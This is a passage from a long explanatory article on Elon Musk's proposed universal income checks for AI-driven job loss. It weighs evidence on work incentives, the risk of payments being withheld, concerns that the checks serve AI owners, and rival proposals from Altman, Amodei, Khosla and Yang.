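Musk's defense explains why he would save money before spending it, but not why he chose these cuts. Nobody needs a replacement for a contract that is pure waste. But a clinic that depended on US aid does need a replacement, and so does a federal employee who lost a job in 2025 and might receive a check in 2028. People abroad who relied on USAID would probably never get a check.

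Musk's critics sometimes blame him for too much. DOGE had no power to rewrite Social Security or Medicare. Congress added Medicaid work requirements and shifted some food assistance costs to the states through the 2025 bill, which Musk opposed. He complained that DOGE had become a "scapegoat" for cuts it had nothing to do with, and in some cases he was probably right.

But Musk opposed the bill because it would increase the deficit, and Lake does not quote him objecting to its cuts to benefits. DOGE also ended programs before anyone had planned what would replace them. It could instead have started with the duplicate contracts and unused offices it said it was looking for, and left aid programs running until Congress had created another source of support. Many Democrats cite DOGE's cuts to explain why they distrust Musk's promise of checks.

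## Would large checks stop people working or make them dependent on government?

Musk's conservative and libertarian critics worry about how the checks would affect recipients. Reason argues that generous payments would cause the joblessness Musk wants them to relieve. AI will destroy some people's jobs before they have found new ones, and someone with a comfortable government income may never look for another.

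Others object to the power the checks would give the government. The commentator Justin Haskins told Musk this was "one of the worst ideas you've ever had" and warned that it would expand federal power over ordinary Americans, according to The Washington Times. The influencer Richard Heart suggested that the government might withhold payments for political reasons. The Vigilant Fox, another X account, replied instead that no check can replace the purpose people find in a job.

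In a column for The Epoch Times, *Will AI Make Us Wonderfully Prosperous?*, Jeffrey Tucker supposes that AI displaces 20 million people and the government pays each of them $100,000 a year. He asks why anyone would take a job when they could sign up for an income from taxpayers, and calls the plan "the greatest subsidy that sloths ever enjoyed." The payments would cost $2 trillion a year, the amount Musk once hoped to cut from the budget. Tucker calculates that if the government created the money, the M2 money supply would grow by almost 9 percent a year, and output would have to grow by 10 percent or more to prevent inflation. He thinks such growth is highly unlikely.

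### Two reasons to work less

If the checks go to everyone, the answer to Tucker's question is that people would take a job because they could keep both the check and the wage.

Suppose the check is $3,000 a month and a full-time job pays $2,500. If everyone gets the check, taking the job raises a person's income from $3,000 to $5,500. If only jobless people get it, taking the job lowers their income from $3,000 to $2,500. Economists call this loss of benefits a substitution effect. Under Tucker's version, nobody would gain from a job paying less than $100,000.

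A universal check removes that penalty, but people may still work less because they can afford to. This income effect is the only effect the check itself would have on work. Taxes to fund the check would bring back a substitution effect, because people would keep less of what they earned. Funding it with newly created money would avoid this but could cause inflation.

Tucker says the pandemic payments showed how universal income demoralizes people, but the government made two kinds of payment. The three rounds of checks went to most people whether or not they worked. The unemployed also got a separate supplement of $600 a week (about $2,600 a month) from March to July 2020, which they lost when they went back to work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) cites some evidence that the more generous unemployment benefits slowed the recovery in employment.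 That is a reason not to limit Musk's checks to the unemployed, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a universal payment.

### What the experiments found

The best American evidence on the income effect comes from the OpenResearch trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Researchers chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois at random to receive $1,000 a month, and paid a comparison group $50 a month. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar trial in Germany among people who lived alone and were not unemployed when it began. Jones and Marinescu have studied how the Alaska dividend affects work. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records to compare lottery winners'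 earnings before and after they won.

| Study | Payment | People studied | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 recipients, 2,000 in the comparison group | Participation in the labor market down 4.1 percentage points; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Bernhard and colleagues | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 recipients, 1,580 in the comparison group | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
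| Jones and Marinescu | A yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) | Alaska's population | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points |
| Golosov and colleagues | Lottery prizes of many sizes | US winners, 1999 to 2016 | Earnings down about 50 cents per dollar of unearned income |

The OpenResearch payments raised household income by about 40 percent. For every dollar a participant received, the household earned about 28 cents less, partly because partners also cut their hours. Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, although some advocates of basic income hope that financial security will let people hold out for them.

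One result bears directly on Reason's argument about the transition. People in the comparison group who were out of work stayed out for an average of 7.8 months, and the payments added 0.8 months to that. So the money did slow the return to work, but not by much. (Some reports give a smaller effect on employment because an earlier version of the paper, still summarized on OpenResearch's website, put the fall in participation at 2.0 points.)

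The German trial may not contradict this, though it seems to. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues can rule out only employment changes larger than 5 points in either direction, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American one. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, therefore overstates the result when it says the feared loss of productivity "did not materialize." It also reports that experts and the public had expected people to cut back on work much more than they did.

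In an experiment, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of their basic unemployment benefits. They kept the money if they found work, which removed much of the disincentive that comes from losing benefits, but employment hardly changed.

Advocates can also point to many small American pilots in which employment rose. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, reviewed 30 randomized pilots and found that employment increased by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.0, probably in large part because most pilots were small. The pilots that reported dropouts lost an average of 37 percent of their participants. In the four largest pilots, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

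The lottery study found the biggest effect. For every $100 they won, households earned $2.30 less a year, and those with the highest incomes cut back most. The same research estimated that a basic income of $12,000 a year would lower average household earnings by more than $6,000, from about $50,000, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. But European lottery studies find noticeably smaller effects, and people who play the lottery may differ from those who don't.

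Reason calls it a "pretty robust finding" that people given cash work less, and may stop altogether if the payments are generous enough. The larger studies mostly support the claim that people work less. The trials provide little evidence on whether people would stop altogether, because none of them paid enough.

### From $1,000 for three years to $3,000 for life

Each OpenResearch participant received $36,000 in total. At $3,000 a month, Musk's checks would pay that much every year.

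The trials probably understate the effect of a large permanent payment on work. Few people can quit their jobs on $1,000 a month, and anyone who did would need another job when the trial ended. Someone who expected $3,000 a month for life could leave work for good or never start a career. In the OpenResearch study, the effects on work grew over the three years.

The size of a payment may change how it affects work. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) tested cash grants of different sizes in Rwanda. A medium grant raised productive work by 6.5 hours a week, perhaps because people used the money to expand their businesses or farms. The largest grant had no clear effect.

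Alaska's dividend is permanent and universal, but the 2019 payment was less than 5 percent of $36,000.

Corinth and Mayhew's four largest pilots imply that raising incomes by 10 percent lowers employment by about 1.8 percent. A $36,000 check would raise the median adult's income by about 90 percent. If that relationship held, employment would fall by 16 percent, or about 27 million people, almost four times the number who were unemployed in November. This is a rough indication of scale rather than a forecast, because nobody has tested a payment anywhere near this large. But it suggests that Reason is right about 2026, because checks of $3,000 a month would probably put far more people out of work than AI has so far.

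A national program would also have effects that a trial can't measure. Employers can replace 1,000 people who work less, but if millions do, employers have to raise wages, which would bring some people back to work. But Corinth and Mayhew point out that a permanent universal payment could weaken the social expectation that adults work. Landry (2024) adds in *Guaranteed Income Pilots* that a pilot can be run without deciding how the government would pay for a national program. Donors funded the German and OpenResearch payments, so nobody's taxes went up.

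### If there is little work left to find

Reason's objection applies only if there are jobs for people to turn down. If machines can do nearly everything better and more cheaply, as Musk expects, people staying home would hardly affect the economy. In the earlier example, where a school can get a lesson plan from a machine for 50 cents, a teacher who quits reduces economic output by about 50 cents an hour.

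People quitting work would be a bigger problem during the transition, when growth in Korinek and Suh's model still depends on tasks that only people can do. If AI has taken over accounting but not nursing, and nurses quit because of large checks, hospitals will treat fewer patients or pay much more for staff. There will also be less for the new money to buy, so Musk's condition for avoiding inflation will be harder to meet.

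The checks could help if displaced workers used them to retrain. In Germany, the share of recipients in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points, but the OpenResearch trial found no significant effect on whether recipients earned degrees. A payment that started small and grew as employers needed fewer people would do less damage than one that started at $3,000.

### Could the government withhold the checks?

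Heart's fear has a precedent in Social Security. In 1954 Congress ended benefits for people deported on certain grounds, including past membership in the Communist Party. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who had paid into the system for 19 years, lost his pension when the government deported him in 1956. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), ruling that workers have no accrued property right to their benefits.

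In a more recent case, while Musk was leading DOGE, the Social Security Administration listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead, the Associated Press reported in April 2025. This made it very hard for them to work or receive benefits. The Trump administration wanted them to leave the country.

Both cases involved immigrants, and millions of retirees criticize the government without losing their pensions. But Musk's checks would also go to people of working age, and if his predictions are right, many of them would have no other income. A threat to stop the payments would be much more frightening for them than for someone with a job.

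The Alaska dividend shows another danger, which is that the government can cut payments people rely on. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later. The state constitution protects the fund that earns the money, but legislators must approve the dividend every year. Walker's cut was not political punishment, since it applied to everyone equally, but people living on the dividend would still have lost about half their income.

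Congress could make the checks harder to withhold in several ways:

- **Simple eligibility rules.** If the law asks only about age and residence, officials have few excuses to stop a payment. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) notes that unconditional programs don't require welfare officials to monitor how recipients behave.
- **Permanent funding.** Congress doesn't vote on Social Security's benefit payments every year, so they continue during government shutdowns.
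- **A hearing before payments stop.** The Supreme Court required this for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterward. The law creating the checks could guarantee the stronger protection.
- **A constitutional amendment.** This would be the strongest protection and by far the hardest to pass. Without it, a later Congress could repeal the other three.

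Some of these protections would make it harder to stop a program that was causing inflation. The law could deal with this by allowing cuts that apply equally to everyone while forbidding officials to single anyone out. That would address Heart's objection better than Haskins's, since Haskins objects to Washington having such a large role at all.

Dependence on government also has to be compared with dependence on an employer. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that people with an unconditional income can more easily refuse bad working conditions because they can afford to leave. One of its authors, Maximilian Kasy, worked on the German trial.

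In *A Radical Solution To The AI Driven Unemployment Problem*, on the website ConservativeHQ, Rasley also fears a "government-dependent class." He suggests requiring any AI or robot that replaces a worker to "adopt" the worker's family and make up the lost income. Those families would then depend on a company that could go bankrupt, and young people who had never had a job would get nothing.

### Work and meaning

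Jay Richards of the conservative Heritage Foundation thinks a basic income would do its worst damage to people's character. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* (2026), he argues that it would trap people in "dependency and purposelessness," particularly those already struggling with addiction. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state." Musk has also acknowledged a problem. According to Fortune (2026), he warned in January that a high income for everyone could come with social unrest, and asked whether people really want a future in which "your job won't matter."

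Research on job loss partly supports Richards. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. They found that although villagers had more free time, they did less with it and even borrowed fewer library books. Jahoda later argued that besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, and gives them status and a shared purpose.

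A recent experiment in the same municipality tested whether a job could restore those things. Its organizers guaranteed work to the long-term unemployed, and almost all of them accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports large improvements in social contact, daily structure and sense of purpose, even though participants' incomes rose by only about €153 a month.

But some of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what other people expect. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement became markedly more satisfied with their lives, even though retiring gave them nothing more to do all day. If hardly anyone had a job, being without one might feel more like retirement than like unemployment. However, a 23-year-old who has never had a job can't look back on a working life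 as retirees can.

Evidence from lottery winners is inconclusive. Most of the studies reviewed in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) report higher life satisfaction after a win, but the effects on mental health range from positive to possibly negative.

Results from the German trial are the best evidence against Richards. Recipients reported a greater sense of purpose and were considerably more satisfied with their lives. They slept more, saw more of their friends and gave some of the money away. In surveys taken 6 and 18 months after the payments ended, an average of about 91 percent of the overall improvement in well-being remained. But in the American OpenResearch trial, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that the American payments did less because recipients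 shared them with their households, which averaged three people.

Most of the Germans kept their jobs, though, which Bohmann and colleagues think probably helped. The trial shows that cash doesn't take away working people's sense of purpose, but it didn't test what happens when a check replaces work altogether.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity recommends combining a basic income for everyone with guaranteed jobs for people who need the structure. That could help during the transition to the economy Musk predicts. But in that economy, a robot could do most of those jobs better, and people might not find much purpose in work they knew nobody needed.

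## Do the checks serve the owners of AI and robots?

A week after Musk's April post, two House Democrats told Semafor why they distrusted it. Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, who has introduced a bill for a basic income pilot, said of the technology billionaires' support, "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York doubted that the billionaires would pay the necessary taxes, which she said "would have to target AI." Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, who has also sponsored a pilot bill, said "Welcome on board" and that it was important for people like them to join the effort.

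Some business writers make the same charge. Hamilton (2026), in *Musk's 'universal high income' serves tech oligarchs more than workers*, an opinion article for The Hill, warns of an "informational feudalism" in which a few oligarchs decide what everyone else gets. Hamilton, who founded a financial software company, thinks people who take jobs away should compensate the workers with their own money. But even Musk's whole fortune, at $1 trillion, would pay everyone $3,000 a month for only about one month.

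The Economist wrote that Musk's choice to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests," but it was referring to his optimism about AI in general, not the checks.

### What Musk owns

Musk's companies are building both the AI and the robots that he expects to replace workers. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and SpaceX now includes his AI company, formerly xAI, which is working on systems for programming and other office work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* that Musk wants Optimus to account for 80 percent of Tesla's value, although the robot has had several production delays. Delivering a million robots is one of the goals that can earn him more shares under a pay plan that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025.

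Musk owns about 45 percent of SpaceX and controls about 82 percent of the votes, according to Bilin Lin's *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (2026). His share of the votes is larger because some SpaceX shares carry ten votes each, while those the public can buy carry one.

Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, the day SpaceX shares began trading. It fell back below that within two weeks, Compton reported in *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026). By 5 October it was back up, at $1.04 trillion, after rising $65 billion in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). SpaceX shares then fell about 13 percent between mid-October and late November.

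So Musk could gain a great deal if AI replaces workers, and lose a great deal if the public turns against AI. Critics who say the checks serve him mean at least three different things: that the checks would calm opposition, keep customers spending, or leave ownership and control where they are.

### Calming opposition to automation

Hamilton argues that government payouts "could reduce resistance to rapid automation," which would benefit the companies selling it. A Pew survey cited in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) points to such resistance, with 71 percent of American adults expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two years. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) listed Musk's checks among the ideas that AI leaders and other billionaires had put forward.

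Musk doesn't seem to expect the checks to prevent unrest. He told Diamandis in January that the country would have both a universal high income and social unrest, and in July he told The Economist that the transition would be "a bumpy road."

Even if Musk's purpose were to calm people, that wouldn't make the checks a bad idea. People who stop opposing automation because they have been properly compensated have not been tricked. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and old-age pensions partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Workers kept their insurance even though the socialists continued to gain votes.

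Hamilton's objection is much stronger against a promise of compensation than against an actual program. Musk's checks have no amount or start date, so his post could make people less worried about losing their jobs without anyone paying them anything.

### Keeping customers

Companies also need people who can afford what their machines make. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem. Suppose ten equal companies sell to the same workers. One saves $30,000 a year by automating a job, and the worker who loses it spends $40,000 less. Only a tenth of that spending, $4,000, would have gone to the company that automated. If each dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit, that company comes out $26,000 ahead while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, even though each automated job leaves the group $10,000 worse off.

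In the model, a company keeps automating until

*s = ℓ/N + kα*

where *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the spending lost per job, *N* is the number of companies, *α* is the share of work the company has automated, and *k* is how quickly further automation gets more expensive. A universal check doesn't appear in this condition. It adds the same amount to spending whether or not a given worker keeps the job, so it raises profits but does not change how much each company automates. (Higher profits might attract new companies, which would make the problem worse, because each would bear a smaller share of the lost spending.)

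That supports Watson Coleman's suspicion that the checks would be good for business, but whether the owners gain depends on who funds them. If owners pay $100 in tax and jobless people spend that $100 on the owners' goods, the owners get their money back but have given away the goods. They gain only if somebody else provides the money. Newly created money, which Musk favors, would spare them the tax. If it caused inflation, people with savings in dollars would bear much of the cost, while a fortune in shares would be better protected.

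In the long run, some owners may not need ordinary customers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine point out in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that an automated economy could produce for other companies and for its owners' projects. One of their examples is colonizing Mars, which is also Musk's stated goal for SpaceX. If robots could build the rockets, mines and power plants, he could pursue that goal without selling anything to the public. The demand argument therefore gives owners a weaker reason to pay for checks after the transition than during it.

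### Income without bargaining power

The most serious version of the charge is about power. Employers and governments have to take workers into account because workers can strike or quit. But if a machine can write a lesson plan for 50 cents, as in the earlier example, a school would have little reason to negotiate with striking teachers.

Before that point, a universal check would strengthen workers. Someone who gets $3,000 a month can stay on strike much longer than someone with nothing, which an employer like Musk is unlikely to want. Once employers no longer need the labor, though, being able to survive without a job gives people no leverage.

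Drago and Laine argue that governments would then have less reason to look after their citizens. A government that depends on taxes from workers benefits when they are healthy, educated and productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would disappear. They call this the "intelligence curse," after the "resource curse," the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and more poverty than their wealth would suggest.

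The change would show up in the sources of government revenue. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes provided only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

Their evidence shows that resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers think they face, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion.

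*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument but overlooks this variation. It wrongly lists both Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty."

The Oman case is still not very comforting for people who would live on Musk's checks. If rulers share wealth because they fear their people, they may share less once robots can replace soldiers and police as well as other workers.

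### Whether voting would be enough

One reply is that Americans could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers a similar worry by saying that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired Americans, for example, have no labor to withhold, yet politicians are reluctant to cut Social Security because retirees vote in large numbers.

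Drago and Laine report that Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political damage oil can cause. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. The United States is also already a democracy, so it has a better chance of sharing AI wealth than most oil states had of sharing oil wealth.

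But retirees are a minority, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to expect to need the checks. They could also threaten to leave. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says some form of basic income may become necessary under nearly full automation, but that countries would probably have to coordinate because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad. Voters could still secure the checks, but they would have to rely on elections alone, while today they can also stop work.

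The intelligence curse is therefore better understood as a risk than a forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, also calls it a hypothesis. No country has yet automated most of its work, and oil states differ from the United States in many ways besides their source of revenue.

One proposal is meant to give people back something they could withhold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that governments give each citizen a digital key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or rent out. If enough people refused to rent out their shares, companies would have less computing power, much as a strike leaves them with less labor. One person's refusal would make no difference, so people would need something like a union. The government might be able to cancel the keys, as it could cancel the checks, but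 that would take property from millions of people at once.

### Musk's answer on sharing ownership

In July, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked Musk about giving the public a share in the gains from AI. He said this was one reason he had listed SpaceX on the stock market. A private company can have only a few thousand shareholders, he said, while a public one can have millions.

That is true, but the public had to buy the shares. The price already reflected much of the profit investors expected from AI, so buyers got an ordinary investment with the usual risk. Anyone who paid the opening price of $150 in June had lost about 15 percent by 25 November. A person selling 4 percent of their holding each year would need $900,000 of stock, or about 7,000 shares, to draw $36,000 a year. The people most likely to need Musk's checks are the least able to buy that much. The richest tenth of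 American households own nearly 90 percent of the stock that households hold.

Minton Beddoes then asked whether companies should distribute shares to ordinary Americans, and Musk talked about how much tax he pays. He said his remaining wealth mainly gives him control over his companies' direction for a time. He defended that control by saying it lets him invest for the next five or ten years without pressure from investors over quarterly earnings. Neither the listing nor the checks would take that control away from him.

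By October he had moved toward giving shares away. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that after Anthropic, a rival AI company, announced a public benefit fund, Musk urged it to give shares to the public and then promised every American child one share of SpaceX. On 25 November he doubled the offer to two shares, one from SpaceX and one from him. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) values the gift at about $18 billion. Lin quotes him promising every child another share each year, though he has not explained how that would work.

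The shares are supposed to go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. Adults get no shares, even if they have already lost a job to AI. Families generally have to keep donated shares for five years, though for older children the restriction lifts sooner, at the close of the year in which they turn 17. SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts that parents haven't claimed will qualify.

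Two shares were worth about $255 when Musk made the offer. If 70 million children each received two, they would own about 1 percent of SpaceX and have about 0.2 percent of the votes. A child who got one share a year for 18 years would have shares worth about $2,300 at the November price, less than a single $3,000 check. Diamandis argues that ownership is still better than checks because "a paycheck gets spent" while shares can grow in value. That growth could matter a lot over several decades, but someone who has lost their wages needs money to spend now.

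Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, thinks Musk would benefit more than the children. She says in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the original $10 billion gift could save him about $7 billion in tax if he gave it through a charity. Musk has not said he will do this.

### How much the motive matters

A policy can benefit both the person proposing it and everyone else. Musk also predicted a universal income in 2016, years before he founded xAI or announced a robot, so his current holdings can't be the only reason he supports one.

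Musk's interests are more useful for understanding which version of a universal income he supports. Such an income could come with higher taxes on capital, public ownership of AI companies, or large grants of voting shares. Musk has instead proposed checks funded with new money, reportedly rejected government stakes in AI companies, and offered children too few shares to affect who runs SpaceX. Each choice leaves his control intact. He may sincerely think this policy is best, but someone trying to protect his position would choose much the same one.

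The share gift would cost Musk about $13 billion at the November price, counting his own shares and his part of the dilution from SpaceX's new shares. That is less than a third of what the Sanders and Khanna billionaire tax would have taken from him in one year, and he can stop giving at any time.

Ioana Marinescu, the economist who studied Alaska's dividend, worries that people who get rich from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She told Rogelberg that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and who will lose. That is a good reason for Congress to settle the funding early, while many future winners might still agree to pay for fear of being among the losers.

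## What other technology leaders proposed in spring 2026

Between late March and late June 2026, several other people in the technology industry described how Americans might share in the gains from AI. Unlike Musk, none of them proposed funding this by creating money. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted people to own part of the AI economy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supported a long-term income only if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed starting with a tax cut, and Andrew Yang wanted a universal income as soon as possible.

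### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman helped fund the OpenResearch trial of $1,000 monthly payments. In May 2024, shortly before the trial's first results came out, he suggested on a podcast that people might get "universal basic compute" instead. TechSpot quotes him imagining that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute," meaning a share of the computing power for a future OpenAI model. In his example, people could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He did not say how big each share would be or who would provide it.

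In 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he wanted people to have an ownership share in whatever AI creates, according to Rajan. He called this universal basic wealth, then said he disliked the word "basic" and would prefer "universal extreme wealth for everybody."

OpenAI published a more sober proposal on 6 April 2026, eleven days before Musk's post. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a 13-page paper covering both ideas in its title, along with safety nets that would start automatically. The fund would own assets on behalf of every citizen. It could invest in both AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares today. Gardels quotes the part about the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

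OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves open where the fund's first assets would come from, suggesting only that policymakers and AI companies work this out together. It presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion. Altman was more specific in a 2021 essay, which proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year.

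At the end of April, Altman told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in a basic income as strongly as he once had. Asia Business Daily reports that he thought cash alone would not deal with the concentration of wealth. Semafor reports that he had already offered in 2025 to cede some of OpenAI's equity to the Trump administration, and that he envisioned a cross between Alaska's oil fund and the new Trump Accounts for children.

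In July, OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed a 5 percent stake in the company, with similar stakes from other AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other companies had indicated that they would take part.

### Amodei's conditional income support

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared on 10 June, the same day Axios reported on it in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei writes that if job losses are large and permanently lower the demand for labor, a significant fraction of the labor force will probably need long-term income support. He names a universal basic income as one possibility and suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no amount or tax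 rate.

Amodei, whom Knight counts among the AI leaders who propose a basic income, does so only conditionally. He would start with measures that keep people in work, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

A longer policy paper from Anthropic (2026) ties the response to the unemployment rate:

- **About 5 percent.** The government would expand investment accounts, seeded at birth, until they covered all working-age adults, and would let them hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance to people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one.
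- **About 10 percent.** Unemployment insurance would last longer. People who had exhausted it, or who had searched for a first job without success, could get monthly payments.
- **Above historical peaks.** Anthropic lists a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes as candidates, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies."

Two of these measures would reach people whom a program limited to the unemployed could miss. Wage insurance would help a bookkeeper who once earned $60,000 and now stocks shelves for $30,000. If it covered half the difference, she would get $15,000 a year for as long as it lasted. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance raises employment and pays for itself, but also less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. The monthly payments could reach a 23-year-old who never gets a first programming job. But they would presumably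 stop once the recipient found work, which would discourage taking a job in a way that a universal check would not.

Anthropic acknowledges that the unemployment rate misses some of the harm AI might do. It would also watch wages and labor force participation, but it sets no thresholds for them. With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work to reach the second level. The third level is vague. The official monthly rate peaked at 14.8 percent in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent.

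The accounts would start right away because they need time to grow. A $1,000 deposit that earned 7 percent a year would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years, slightly more than one of the $3,000 monthly checks discussed for Musk's plan. Anthropic says the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

On 18 October, four months after the essay, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percentage points each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations," and cites workers displaced by AI as an example of the problems it could address. But the company owns the fund outright, so nobody outside the company has a right to a payment.

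### Yang's reply and Khosla's tax plan

Yang said in a two-sentence reply to Musk in April, quoted by Fox Business, that he expected AI to eventually pay for a universal income and wanted that to happen "ASAP." He didn't say how AI would fund it or how much people would get.

Yang's 2020 campaign plan was much more specific. It offered every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded mainly by a 10 percent value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that businesses pay at each stage of production. Paying all 267 million U.S. adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or somewhat less if only citizens qualified. A 10 percent tax on all American consumption would raise about $2.1 trillion before any exemptions, so Yang also needed other taxes and savings on existing benefits. Even so, his plan included more practical detail than anything Musk has published.

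Khosla made his proposal in an X post on 17 February, which TechSpot reproduces, and repeated it in late March. He would abolish federal income tax for people who earn less than $100,000, starting in 2030, and tax capital gains at the same rates as wages. His reason is that AI will "favor capital over labor" (Fortune, 2026). He says the change would free 125 million people from income tax without reducing government revenue.

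Under the plan, a single worker earning $60,000 would save roughly $5,000 a year, but someone who lost that job and had no other income would save nothing. The plan would suit an economy in which AI pushes wages down but most people still have jobs.

The claim about revenue is also doubtful. People with incomes below $100,000 paid more than $250 billion in federal income tax in 2022, roughly an eighth of the total. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that raising the top capital gains rate to 39.6 percent would lose $33 billion over ten years, because investors would sell less and hold more until death, when the gain escapes income tax. Taxing gains at death as well would instead raise $113 billion over the ten years, still less than half of one year's cost. Khosla would close other tax breaks too, but those changes would have to raise most of the money. Amodei's capital gains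 option has the same weakness.

In March, Khosla predicted that by 2040 an income of $10,000 would buy more than $100,000 does now, and that governments could then provide that income through a basic income or a wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026). Paying everyone $10,000 a year would cost $3.4 trillion, about a tenth of today's GDP. Like Musk, he relies on falling prices to increase what a basic payment can buy.

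Khosla differs from Musk on whether abundance would reach everyone. In July, after Musk told The Economist that money won't matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traces the warning to Khosla's 2024 essay, which describes a small elite thriving while everyone else faces economic instability. Khosla is right that producing abundance and distributing it are separate problems, because Musk's rule about money and output could hold even if Congress approved no payments.

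### Technology leaders who object

Some people in the industry reject such payments altogether. Pratyush Rai of Merlin AI, for example, raised the objection about competition for houses and schools. The investor Marc Andreessen made his remark about "zoo animals" earlier, in a manifesto he published in October 2023.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes public ownership of AI companies. He warned against nationalizing them in early June, while Trump was considering public stakes in them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A year earlier, he had dismissed a future in which people live on government benefits as a fantasy of the left.

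Their objections apply to different plans. Sacks's warning about nationalization does not apply to a check funded by ordinary taxes. Andreessen's fear of dependence applies more to a monthly government payment than to shares that people own outright and can sell.

### The plans compared

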